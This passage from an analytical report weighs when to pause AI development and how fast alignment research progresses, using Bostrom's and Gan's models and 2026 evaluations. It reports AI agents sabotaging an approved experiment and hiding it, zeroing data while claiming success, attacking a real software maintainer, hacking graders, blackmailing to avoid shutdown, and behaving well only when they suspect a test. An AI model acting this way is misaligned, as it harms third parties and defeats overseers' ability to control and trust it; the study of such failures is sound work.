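Bostrom expects a much more sudden change in what research can achieve. In what he calls Phase 1, before companies can build the most capable AI, researchers can work on theory and study weaker systems. But they don't know what algorithms and architecture the final system will use, which limits what they can test. He therefore expects moderate progress.

Phase 2 begins once the system exists and its developers could deploy it. Researchers can then run it under controlled conditions, probe it for failures while gradually raising its capabilities, and use it to help with safety research. Bostrom uses the term "safety windfall" for the burst of progress this brings. Progress slows as researchers use up the most promising ideas, so he divides Phase 2 into four stages. The last column of the table adds an invented example that starts from a 50 percent risk.

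| Stage | Length | Pace of safety progress | Risk at the end of the stage in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | weeks to months | very rapid | 35 percent |
| 2b | about a year | fast | 24.5 percent |
| 2c | several years | similar to Phase 1 | 20 percent |
| 2d | indefinite | very slow | falls by about 0.2 points a year |

In the example, stage 2a lasts three months and removes 30 percent of the risk, 2b lasts a year and removes 30 percent of what is left, 2c removes 5 percent of the remaining risk a year for four years, and 2d removes 1 percent a year. With the death rates in Bostrom's basic model, the best pause for people now alive lasts 15 months, until the end of 2b. Research then removes only 5 percent a year, and at that pace his formula makes it better to launch once the risk is below 32 percent. If the risk were still 40 percent at the end of 2b, it would be worth waiting longer.

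For many starting risks, Bostrom finds that it is best to pause for a few months or a few years once the system exists. If people could also choose the length of Phase 1, he finds that in many scenarios they should hurry through it, because a year in Phase 1 loses as many lives as a year in Phase 2 and removes less risk than the months just after the system is ready. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

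Counting future people also lengthens the wait here. With a background risk to civilisation of 0.1 percent a year, the best pause in the example is more than 80 years, because even the very slow safety progress of stage 2d reduces risk by more than waiting adds until the danger from AI falls to about 9 percent. The first months of Phase 2 are the most valuable either way, so someone who cares about future generations could agree with Bostrom about when to slow down but want to wait decades longer.

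People can also use time in Phase 2 to learn how dangerous the system is. Bostrom models this with a series of tests, one each time safety work cuts the system's risk by another 20 percent. The probability of failing a test equals the system's actual risk at that point. Suppose the developers think risks of 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 and 99 percent are equally likely, so the expected risk is 50 percent. Safety work first lowers it to 40 percent. Passing the first test then lowers the expected risk to about 24 percent, while failing raises it to about 64 percent.

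The best plan is then to decide when to launch based on test results rather than fix a date in advance. A system that keeps passing its tests launches early, usually within a year or two, while one that keeps failing waits much longer. The tests in this model are crude, but systems can't game them. The tests would be less useful if a system could recognise a test and behave well only during it, or if its developers had already decided to launch whatever the result.

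### Research without strong systems

Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, goes further than Bostrom, arguing that a pause would make alignment research worse because the research depends on a feedback loop. Researchers observe how a system behaves, correct it and look again. If a government had banned systems stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, researchers would have had to test their ideas on systems that, in her view, they could already align fairly well. When each new system is only a little stronger than the last, by contrast, researchers can use older, thoroughly tested systems to help align it.

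Belrose's evidence is the period before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, which she calls the last "pause". People who worried about advanced AI had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy online and occasionally ran toy experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was at the forefront of the theoretical work, has since admitted that its efforts failed. Belrose adds that many researchers now regard Stuart Russell's work on "assistance games", in which a machine must learn what a person wants while helping them, as mostly irrelevant to modern AI. She thinks some of the theory did harm by spreading misleading ideas about how AI would behave. She predicts that a pause would bring another "winter", in which plausible but false theories become orthodoxy because no experiment can refute them.

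This history shows that research can go badly wrong when there is nothing suitable to test it on, but it is weak evidence about a pause. Before 2020 the field was small and large language models barely existed. Researchers who had to stop at GPT-4 could still have spent years studying how it behaved, how it failed and what was going on inside it. Research might well have slowed, but it wouldn't have returned to purely philosophical work.

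Belrose also relied on the view that GPT-4 could hardly be much better aligned than it was. Since then, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, has described an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" scoring their performance. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, the company he runs. These failures count against her optimism about alignment, but they support her point about feedback, because researchers couldn't have studied this behaviour in systems too weak to produce it.

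Amodei uses that point to argue for slowing down now. He thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. The models of the day couldn't act coherently as agents or do much deceiving, cheating or hacking. Slowing down to study their alignment, he writes, was like trying to "study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes that if slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used it for alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

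In the terms of Gan's model, Amodei is claiming that m was close to zero in 2023 and is now large. He gives no figure, and Gan comments that the argument is a reason for optimism but not a number a regulator can rely on. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the answer, since his company was racing to build stronger models in 2023 and would be among those slowing down now. That interest may have made him too quick to dismiss a pause then. It seems less likely to make him exaggerate the value of one now, unless he expects a coordinated slowdown to benefit the companies already in front.

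A more serious worry is that the same argument can be made again at any later date. People in 2029 could dismiss the models of 2026 as too primitive and say that only now do they have something worth studying. The best test is whether current systems already show, on a small scale, the failures people fear in stronger ones. GPT-4 mostly did not, but current agents do. Researchers can now try to fix an actual tendency to cheat or to attack outside systems, and check whether the fix worked. They still can't check whether it would work on a much more capable system, so the value of studying today's models depends heavily on how well the lessons carry over.

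### The case for starting early

Some of the preparation for handling AI safely takes time but doesn't require stronger AI. Universities have to train researchers, governments have to set up regulators, and outside evaluators have to learn how to inspect a company. Amodei says pacing would also give the public more time to deliberate about how to use the technology. A pause in 2023 would have given people more time for all of this, so it would have had some benefit even if he is right that it would have done little for alignment research.

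The value of a delay depends on which stretch of time matters most. A six-month pause in 2023 would have added six months to the total time before superintelligence. It would not have lengthened the period between the first models worth studying and the first really dangerous ones, because both would have arrived six months later. People who think that alignment is very hard and that early work carries over will value the total time, while those who think that only work on strong systems counts will want to save any delay for the later period.

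Early work sometimes carries over. Belrose's first example of progress in alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. In 2017, three years before GPT-3, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, showed that the method could teach simulated robots and programs playing Atari games. It later became a standard way to turn language models into helpful assistants. This toy experiment turned out to be among the most useful results of the theory-first years, but nobody could have known that in 2017, and much of the other work from those years led nowhere. The history fits Gan's cases in which part of the early knowledge fades better than the idea that early research is useless.

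Waiting for the dangerous system also leaves little time to use it. In Gan's example, the company crosses the upper half of the capability range in only three months. If it takes its 12-month pause at month 15, about halfway up, and research is as productive as before, his formulas give a remaining risk of about 50 percent, compared with 15 percent for the same pause at the start. Better research couldn't fully make up the difference, because by month 15 the company has already been exposed to about a quarter of the total hazard. Even if researchers could instantly remove all the remaining danger, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period would be about 29 percent.

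These figures count heavily against a late pause because, in Gan's model, a strong system is dangerous for as long as it exists. At the end of the takeoff period, even after everything the company has learned, keeping the final system running carries a state hazard of 0.6 a month, or about a 45 percent chance of catastrophe each month. In Bostrom's model, the danger comes from launching the system, and researchers can safely study it for a year beforehand. Building the system quickly and then pausing before launch makes sense if Bostrom's model is right about this, but if it is wrong, that is the most dangerous time to pause.

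A system that is only being tested probably still poses some risk, but less than one released to millions of customers, since developers can shut it down between experiments or run it on isolated computers. The incident Amodei describes is a reason not to treat testing as safe. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a swarm with greater capabilities and similar misalignment could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Bostrom accounts for part of this risk in a variant of his model where ordinary death rates double once the system exists, and finds that the best pauses become only modestly shorter. But the doubled rate is 5 percent a year, many times lower than the danger at the end of Gan's takeoff period.

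Bostrom's strongest argument against pausing early is political. People may conclude that an early pause was pointless and refuse another later, when it would be useful. Companies and governments might agree to only one long pause, and using it on weak systems would then be a serious mistake, even if the research did some good.

Restraint may not have to come at a single moment. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith favors restraints at every new level of capability, with clear standards for moving on to the next. He thinks it is misleading to picture one big pause in which researchers solve alignment, after which the race resumes. Under his approach, researchers would work on the actual systems available at each level, and AI systems would do much of the research. He argues that time still matters when AI does the work, because automated researchers also need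 time to finish it.

Stopping at several levels would also reduce the problem of fading knowledge. If half of what researchers know becomes useless over Gan's whole takeoff period, only about 7 percent becomes useless over a tenth of the capability range, so lessons from one level would mostly still apply at the next. The later stops would be the hardest to justify on his figures, because each month at a high level of capability is dangerous in itself. They would be worth making only if safety research had already made systems at those levels much less dangerous than he assumes, or if researchers were learning much faster by then.

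## What is known about how fast alignment improves

Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research itself. Researchers do measure how often AI models misbehave in tests, and since 2025 developers and government institutes have run similar tests on successive generations of models. Researchers have also begun to measure how well AI systems do safety research. This evidence is indirect, because a model that misbehaves half as often isn't necessarily half as likely to cause a catastrophe. But it bears on whether the true rate of improvement is nearer to McAleese's guess of one percentage point a year or to the 35 points that Gan's model takes from the AI Futures Project.

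### Old failures shrink and new ones turn up

In 2025, researchers reported simulations in which leading models blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those simulations, according to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). That paper also describes a search for new failures in models from six companies, which found four kinds: models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence later decisions, and coached people to disclose confidential information.

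In one of the new simulations, an AI agent does alignment research inside an AI company and objects to an experiment that its managers have approved. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run it replaced the data the experiment depended on with zeros, reported success, and admitted the change only when the project lead questioned it directly. Lynch and colleagues ran eleven other models through the same simulation 20 times each, and only one model hid an intervention, in a single run.

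Many of the others interfered openly, and their rates don't follow a trend. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs are too few to rank models. They also refined the simulation mainly on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody had found a version that would make it interfere more often.

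The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had looked for similar behaviour a few months earlier. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed case. That result alone would have given too optimistic a picture of Gemini 3.1 Pro. AISI calls tests of this kind "still nascent" in *Investigating models for misalignment*. Alignment tests try to find out what a model will do, which is much harder to establish from a simulation than what it can do.

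Developers seem able to reduce a particular failure within about a year of learning about it. Nobody knows how many failures remain, and a newer model can be worse than the one before. In September, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

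The episode is good evidence that alignment doesn't improve automatically with each generation, and that a company will sometimes act on a bad result. It doesn't show how fast alignment improves, because OpenAI could have met its standard in November by solving the problem or just by avoiding whatever had gone wrong in one model's training.

### The July incident and its replay

The most detailed comparison between generations came from an accident. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well several models could break into computer systems. Each agent had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network, and AISI had left internet access on. In the worst run, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The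 attack did no harm. Agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident with a simulated internet. During long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. They took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let Mythos 5 continue. With about four such additions, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But even with 16 additions, it attacked every time. When they also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still did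 so in 3 of 25 runs.

A model appears much better aligned when asked what it should do than when observed halfway through a difficult task, so progress can't be measured with the easiest test, which is to ask it.

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges that tempted a model to attack someone outside the exercise, and tested eight models on them. The table shows how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, with each company's oldest model first.

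| Company | Model | Share of runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 percent |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 60 percent |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 1 percent |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 percent |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 percent |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0 percent |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 percent |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32 percent |

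Anthropic's last four models seem to show alignment improving very fast, while the attack rates of OpenAI's models are rising. Part of that rise may come from growing ability. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not attack, the reasons they wrote down were mostly practical obstacles, such as failing to register an account. GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour, since a more capable model with the same tendencies would get round the obstacles. The newer Claude models mostly gave a better reason, that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

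### Why good behaviour in a test can mislead

The newer Claude models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in its reasoning in only 2 percent of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently on an ordinary task, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the fall from 60 percent to zero came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

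Suppose a model would attack in 60 percent of the challenges if it took them for real work, but never attacks when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a fraction *a* of them, researchers observe an attack rate of 0.6 × (1 − *a*). When *a* is 98 percent, the observed rate is about 1 percent, although the model would be just as dangerous outside the laboratory. Test recognition alone can therefore explain Opus 5's result, but only if Opus 5 recognises almost every test.

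Anthropic estimates how often that happens with tools that read a model's internal states to judge whether awareness of testing shaped what it did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema 2026) collects the results from the company's system cards, the reports that developers publish on a new model's tests. In Anthropic's general behavioural audits, awareness shaped a choice in 32 percent of transcripts for Opus 5, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2, the newest. If the 32 percent held for AISI's challenges too, awareness would explain a fall in the attack rate from 60 percent to about 41, and the rest of the fall to 1 percent would be real improvement. This probably overstates the improvement, because a hacking exercise with no honest solution looks more like a test than most of the situations in a general audit. The paper also criticises Anthropic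 for not reporting how far, or in which direction, this awareness changes behaviour.

The newer models did worse in Anthropic's own replication than in AISI's tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after a partner had misconfigured a test. In a simulation of one case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 percent. The same two newer models had attacked in 1 percent or less of AISI's challenges. One generation therefore reduced the misbehaviour by a bit over 60 percent in Anthropic's simulation and by more than 98 percent in AISI's challenges. An estimate of the productivity of safety research based on such tests would depend mainly on which test was used.

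Simulations can also make models look worse than they are. In Anthropic's replication, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. In 89 percent of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its 32 percent figure may be too high. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to take misbehaviour seriously even when a model has spotted the simulation. During the July incident, Mythos 5 described the real person it was attacking as simulated, on poor evidence. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer must be an AI, though many human programmers keep such files.

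Anthropic found that biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on with its task, had generally declined over successive Claude models. The best evidence that training itself helped comes from an experiment in which Anthropic added more alignment exercises to a model's training, and biased reasoning fell further on a test that the training had not included. This is more persuasive than the trend because successive models differ in many ways. But Anthropic could not find a root cause, and its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Those audits had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution.

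### The developers' own ratings

Anthropic also rates the overall risk that its models will cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which is closer to what matters. It judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model, as very low but higher than for earlier models, and said it would have to speed up its work on reducing risk. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic raised the rating from very low to low because the hacking incidents had made it less certain. Three weeks later, it kept the rating at low in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5.

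The rated risk therefore rose while several measured kinds of misbehaviour fell. Both can be right because a more capable model does more damage with the same bad tendency. The danger can therefore grow even while researchers learn, as it does in Gan's model until the end of the takeoff period. The ratings also reflect what the company doesn't know. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

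Nobody can calculate a rate of progress from ratings like "low", especially when the company chooses them itself. The ratings also describe the models of 2026, which can't yet take over from anyone. Still, they are evidence that falling rates of misbehaviour don't translate directly into falling risk.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

Safety research may go much faster than it has so far if AI systems do most of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic by having AI agents work on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

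This is strong evidence about one kind of work. Each failure already had a score, so an agent could try a method, see whether the score fell, and repeat as often as its computing budget allowed. People can judge the result without trusting the agent. It is less clear whether the methods would work on far larger models, or whether a lower score always means a better-behaved model rather than one that has learned to do well on that score.

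Many of the most important alignment problems have no agreed measure of progress. For example, nobody has an agreed way to tell whether a system much smarter than its examiners is concealing its goals. Researchers therefore have to judge which approaches deserve a year of effort before they can see results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested that kind of judgement by giving models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asking which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans and 50 percent for random guessing.

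With 92 pairs, random guessing would reach 60 percent about one time in 26, so even the best model's lead over guessing is shaky. The gap between that model and the humans is much clearer. Sarah Wang (2026) repeated the test in November in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored near chance and one below it. Differences of ten points are within the noise of so small a test, so these scores don't prove that models got worse, but they show no sign of the rapid improvement that models made in coding and mathematics over the same months.

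TASTE also has a weakness, because it measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. A model with better judgement than the experts would score badly too. Such a model is possible, but nobody could rely on it without some other reason to believe it.

How much automation speeds up alignment research depends on the share of the work it can't do. If half of the work consists of scored problems and AI makes that half ten times as fast, the research as a whole goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI finished that half instantly, the research would go only twice as fast. If scored problems made up 90 percent of the work, the same tenfold speed-up would make the research more than five times as fast.

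The July incident shows how a problem moves from one category to the other. Nobody had thought to test for this failure before it happened. Afterwards, AISI and Anthropic could write a scored test for it, and agents like those of Chen and colleagues could start lowering the score. Automation shortens that last stage, but it took an accident to reach it. For failures that a civilisation would see only once, such as a successful takeover, researchers would have to specify the problem before the accident happened.

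### A year or two, or many years

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks the extra year or two of alignment research that Amodei hopes to gain is too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a 1 December reply to a second essay by Amodei, Lifland (2026) argues that getting the risk very low takes many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe that researchers, even with AI helping them, are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence.

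Amodei's estimate rests mainly on how much researchers can learn from current models. He also believes it is possible to build AI safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland's estimate rests on a higher standard of proof and on doubt about the companies' plans for automated safety research, which he calls "nebulous". Neither derives a number of years from data.

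They differ partly because their starting points and targets differ. The table shows a new calculation that uses Gan's method of adding up hazard and assumes that research removes a constant share of the total hazard each year.

| Hazard removed per year | Risk at the start | Risk after two years | Years until the risk is 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 10 percent | 2.6 percent | 3.4 |
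| 50 percent | 75 percent | 29 percent | 7.1 |
| 10 percent | 10 percent | 8.2 percent | 22 |
| 10 percent | 75 percent | 67 percent | 47 |

Someone who puts the initial risk at 10 percent, as many AI researchers do, and thinks each year of research halves it will say that a two-year delay greatly reduces the risk. Someone who starts from the AI Futures Project's estimate of 75 percent could agree that research halves the risk each year and still want a seven-year delay. If research removes only a tenth of the risk each year, a two-year delay achieves little from either starting point.

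Lifland, however, reads Amodei as promising more than a great reduction in risk. He thinks Amodei expects the right choices to make the risk very small without much international coordination, and so within whatever time the democracies can take on their own. The evidence so far doesn't support that much confidence. It does support Amodei's view that time spent on current models is productive, since researchers have reduced the failures they could measure, sometimes within months. But the results on TASTE and the failures that pre-release audits missed support Lifland's view that high confidence is further off, because it requires knowing about the failures nobody has listed. His estimate of "many years" could still be too long. Research might suddenly get easier once somebody finds a reliable way to read a model's goals from the inside, and trends in misbehaviour wouldn't predict that.

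### Waiting to find out how bad the odds are

Delaying AI can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make AI safer, provided that people learn how dangerous AI is and act on what they learn. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A society deciding whether to build on a wild area can always build later, but it can't restore the wilderness if it regrets building. When it expects to learn more about what the area is worth, leaving it alone has a value beyond the ordinary benefits of preserving it, because the choice stays open. Economists call this quasi-option value.

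Suppose a system's chance of causing a catastrophe is either 10 percent or 70 percent, with both equally likely. A successful launch is worth 1, a catastrophe 0, and carrying on without superintelligence 0.5. The average risk is 40 percent, so launching now is worth 0.6, which is better than never launching. If people could wait and learn the true risk, they would launch at 10 percent, for an expected 0.9, and not launch at 70 percent, for 0.5. Waiting is then worth 0.7 on average, a gain of 0.1, even though research has not reduced either risk. Waiting can therefore help even if the fixed-odds hypothesis is true, but the gain is zero if developers would launch whatever they learned.

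Real tests don't reveal the true risk. In Bostrom's model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk, so in the example the safer system would pass a single test nine times in ten and the dangerous one three times in ten. Launching is worth 0.75 after a pass but only 0.375 after a failure, so it is better not to launch a system that fails. Testing once and launching only after a pass is worth 0.65 on average and provides half the gain that perfect knowledge would.

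Crude tests like these are good at catching terrible systems but bad at distinguishing similar levels of risk. If the risk is either 10 or 20 percent, the safer system is only 1.125 times as likely to pass, and it takes ten passes in a row to move from even odds to about three to one that the risk is 10 percent. In Bostrom's model, research cuts the risk by a fifth between tests, so by the tenth test the risk would be about a tenth of what it was, and whether it started at 10 or 20 percent would hardly matter. He finds that testing sometimes shortens the expected delay and sometimes lowers the risk at launch.

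Developers learn much less from testing models that can recognise tests. Suppose the 70 percent system spots half of its tests and always behaves well in those. It then passes 65 percent of the time instead of 30, and the value of testing once and acting on the result falls from 0.65 to 0.615, which removes 70 percent of the gain from testing. If it spotted every test, a pass would provide almost no information, and the developers would do about as well by ignoring it. Research on preventing or detecting test recognition is therefore valuable to anyone who wants to delay in order to learn more.

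Delay isn't fully reversible either. People who die while a society waits can't benefit from its decision, and Bostrom worries that stigma and bureaucracy could make a temporary halt permanent. Arrow and Fisher's argument is a reason to count the options lost by delaying as well as those lost by proceeding, though extinction would eliminate the most.

### Learning by going slowly, or by use

People disagree about whether slowing down is a good way to learn. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2024) models a technology that raises productivity but may cause a disaster. The more widely people have adopted the technology, the more damage the disaster does. Each year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safe, so the best policy in the model is to adopt slowly at first and faster as confidence grows. If the possible damage is large and grows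 with the technology's productivity, adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster.

Joshua Gans (not the Gan of the takeoff model) objects that this depends on how society learns about harms. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025), he argues that if people discover harms only through real use, delaying a technology also delays the evidence. Faster adoption then reveals problems sooner, and the case for it is stronger if people can withdraw the technology afterwards.

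Adopting a technology slowly reduces the risk people run, but it can also leave them knowing little more about whether the technology is dangerous. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one in full use causes a visible disaster at a rate of 0.2 a year. After five years of full use without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 27 percent. If disasters happen in proportion to use, and society adopts the technology at a tenth of the full rate, five years without a disaster lower the chance only to 48 percent.

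The hacking incidents of 2026 partly support Gans's account of learning. Pre-release audits missed the problem, and contact with the real internet exposed it. That didn't require mass adoption, since nine bad runs out of 43 were enough in AISI's case. The investigation afterwards took longer. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, and AISI spent nearly three months on its replay. By the time AISI published the replay in late October, Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Use exposed the problem quickly, but new models then came out faster than anyone could analyze the evidence, which is a reason to slow down even if one accepts Gans's account.

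His argument also depends on people being able to survive and undo the harms. They can treat a model's attack on a software project as a warning and withdraw the model, but nobody could withdraw a successor that had taken control. Wide use of today's models is therefore compatible with great caution about each stronger one. Gan cites a 2026 result by Koh and Sanguanmoo that lends some support to this view. As Gan summarises it, a speed limit that adapts to the evidence gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning about a technology's dangers.

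## Diminishing returns and the risk that time cannot remove

It is convenient to assume that safety research reduces risk by the same percentage every year, but this may be too optimistic. Progress could slow as researchers finish the easy problems, so that each year of delay reduces the risk by a smaller percentage than the last. It could also stop while the risk is still far above zero, because research can't reduce some of the danger. People can often make up for slow progress with more researchers or more time. If progress stops, more time doesn't help, and they must either accept the remaining risk or never build the system.

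### From 50 to 49 and from 2 to 1

McAleese assumed that the risk falls by a constant one percentage point a year. He put the risk from a superintelligence built in 2022 at 50 percent, between Ord's estimate of about 10 percent for this century, which already allows for a large effort to make AI safe, and the 90 percent or more that he thought possible if nobody had done any alignment work. Starting from 50 percent, researchers would need about fifty years to solve alignment, by which he meant lowering the risk to around one in a thousand. He expected diminishing returns, but he also expected the field to grow and its work to become more relevant as people learned what kind of AI the first superintelligence would be. He guessed that these effects would roughly cancel out.

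A reviewer replied that reducing the risk from 50 percent to 49 is unlikely to take as long as reducing it from 2 percent to 1, unless the number of researchers grows exponentially. The first reduction removes a fiftieth of the remaining risk, while the second removes half. If each researcher removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk a year, the field would have to grow faster than exponentially to keep the risk falling in a straight line, doubling in the first 25 years, again in the next twelve and a half, and again in about six more. McAleese accepted that he might have underestimated diminishing returns.

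The disagreement affects how long to wait. If research removes 2 percent of the remaining risk every year, which matches the straight line in its first year, the risk after fifty years is 18 percent instead of zero, and it takes about 308 years to reach one in a thousand. On the impersonal view, with a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is 117 years at a constant 2 percent, with an 85 percent chance of success for civilisation, compared with fifty years and 95 percent under the straight line.

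### When each advance makes the next one harder

Even a constant percentage may be optimistic. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) examined a range of industries, products and firms, and found in all of them that research effort was rising while output per unit of effort fell sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Sustaining it takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to an MIT Sloan article by Relihan, the same economists calculated that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

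Suppose alignment worked the same way, and researchers had to double their effort every 13 years to keep removing 5 percent of the remaining risk a year. If their effort stayed constant, the risk would fall from 50 percent to 14 percent in fifty years, compared with 4 percent if the 5 percent rate continued. Reducing it to 1 percent would take more than a thousand years instead of 76. (If each advance makes the next one harder at this pace, the risk after t years is about 0.5 × (1 + 0.053t)^(−0.96).) The risk would keep falling, but the later improvements would come too slowly for anyone to plan a delay around them.

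This kind of slowdown also widens the gap between the best waits under the two ethical views. For people now alive, the best wait shrinks from 8.8 years to about 6, because further research soon benefits them less than they lose by dying during the wait. On the impersonal view, the best wait grows from 64 years to about 85, and the risk at launch is 10 percent instead of 2 percent.

It is uncertain whether the pattern carries over to alignment. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes a dispute over whether proportional gains are the right way to measure research productivity. A field that adds the same amount of knowledge every year will seem to be slowing down when economists express its gains as percentages. Alignment is also much younger than chip-making, and researchers have recently reduced some failures within months of finding them. But the value of delay depends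 on how many points of risk are removed each year, and by that measure even a steady 5 percent annual cut in the remaining risk is a slowdown, from 2.5 points in the first year to 0.2 in the fiftieth.

Doubling the effort every 13 years would also be easy if AI systems could do the research, since the computing power used to train AI has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. The supply of human researchers would then hardly matter, and the limit would be how much of the work a larger workforce can speed up.

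### Work that extra researchers cannot hurry

Gan's model of a leading AI company includes a guess at this limit. Let s be the share of the company's computing power that goes to safety research, which is normally 5 percent. Researchers then learn at a speed of

0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05)

where 1 is the usual speed. Raising the share to 20 percent raises the speed to 1.5, and doubling the speed takes 45 percent. If the company moved all of its computing power into safety, twenty times the usual amount, researchers would learn only 2.74 times as fast. Learning three times as fast would take 125 percent of what the company has.

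Gan uses this curve to calculate the minimum time needed to make the final system safe enough. In his example, a regulator limits the total hazard from the leading companies to 0.0492 a month. Without any safety knowledge, running the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as this limit allows. Researchers have to halve the danger 5.8 times, and each halving takes 2.9 months even with every chip working on safety, for a total of 17.2 months. Changing the order of the work or slowing development doesn't shorten this. If research is half as productive as he assumes, the minimum is more than 34 months, which is longer than the 30 months available to a company that can accept a year's delay.

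In the basic version of the curve, learning speed depends on the share of computing power, not the amount, so a company with twice as many chips learns no faster. This assumption seems too pessimistic for such a fast-growing industry, and one of Gan's variants relaxes it.

The curve combines two kinds of work, and extra money speeds up one much more than the other. Researchers can split tasks such as searching millions of transcripts for signs of deception, or trying a thousand variations of a training method, among as many people or copies of an AI as they can afford. Other tasks have to be done in sequence, because researchers need the result of one experiment to design the next, or because a fault only shows up after months of ordinary use.

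Suppose a programme requires 100 researcher-years of work that people can divide among themselves and six years of steps that they must take in order, and the two can't overlap. Ten researchers would finish it in 16 years, a hundred in seven, and ten thousand in just over six. Hiring can speed up the divisible work as much as a delay would, without postponing anything. Only a delay helps with the sequential steps, so the case for one is strongest if most of the remaining work is sequential, but nobody has a good estimate of how much is.

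Adding researchers can also help less than expected, even when the work can be divided. McAleese points out that a larger field may suffer from diseconomies of scale, although it also tends to include a few more exceptionally good people. Copies of one AI don't add this variety, and if the original misunderstands a problem, the copies will too. They may work through a chain of reasoning much faster than people, but they still have to wait for training runs to finish.

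### Adding a floor to the formula

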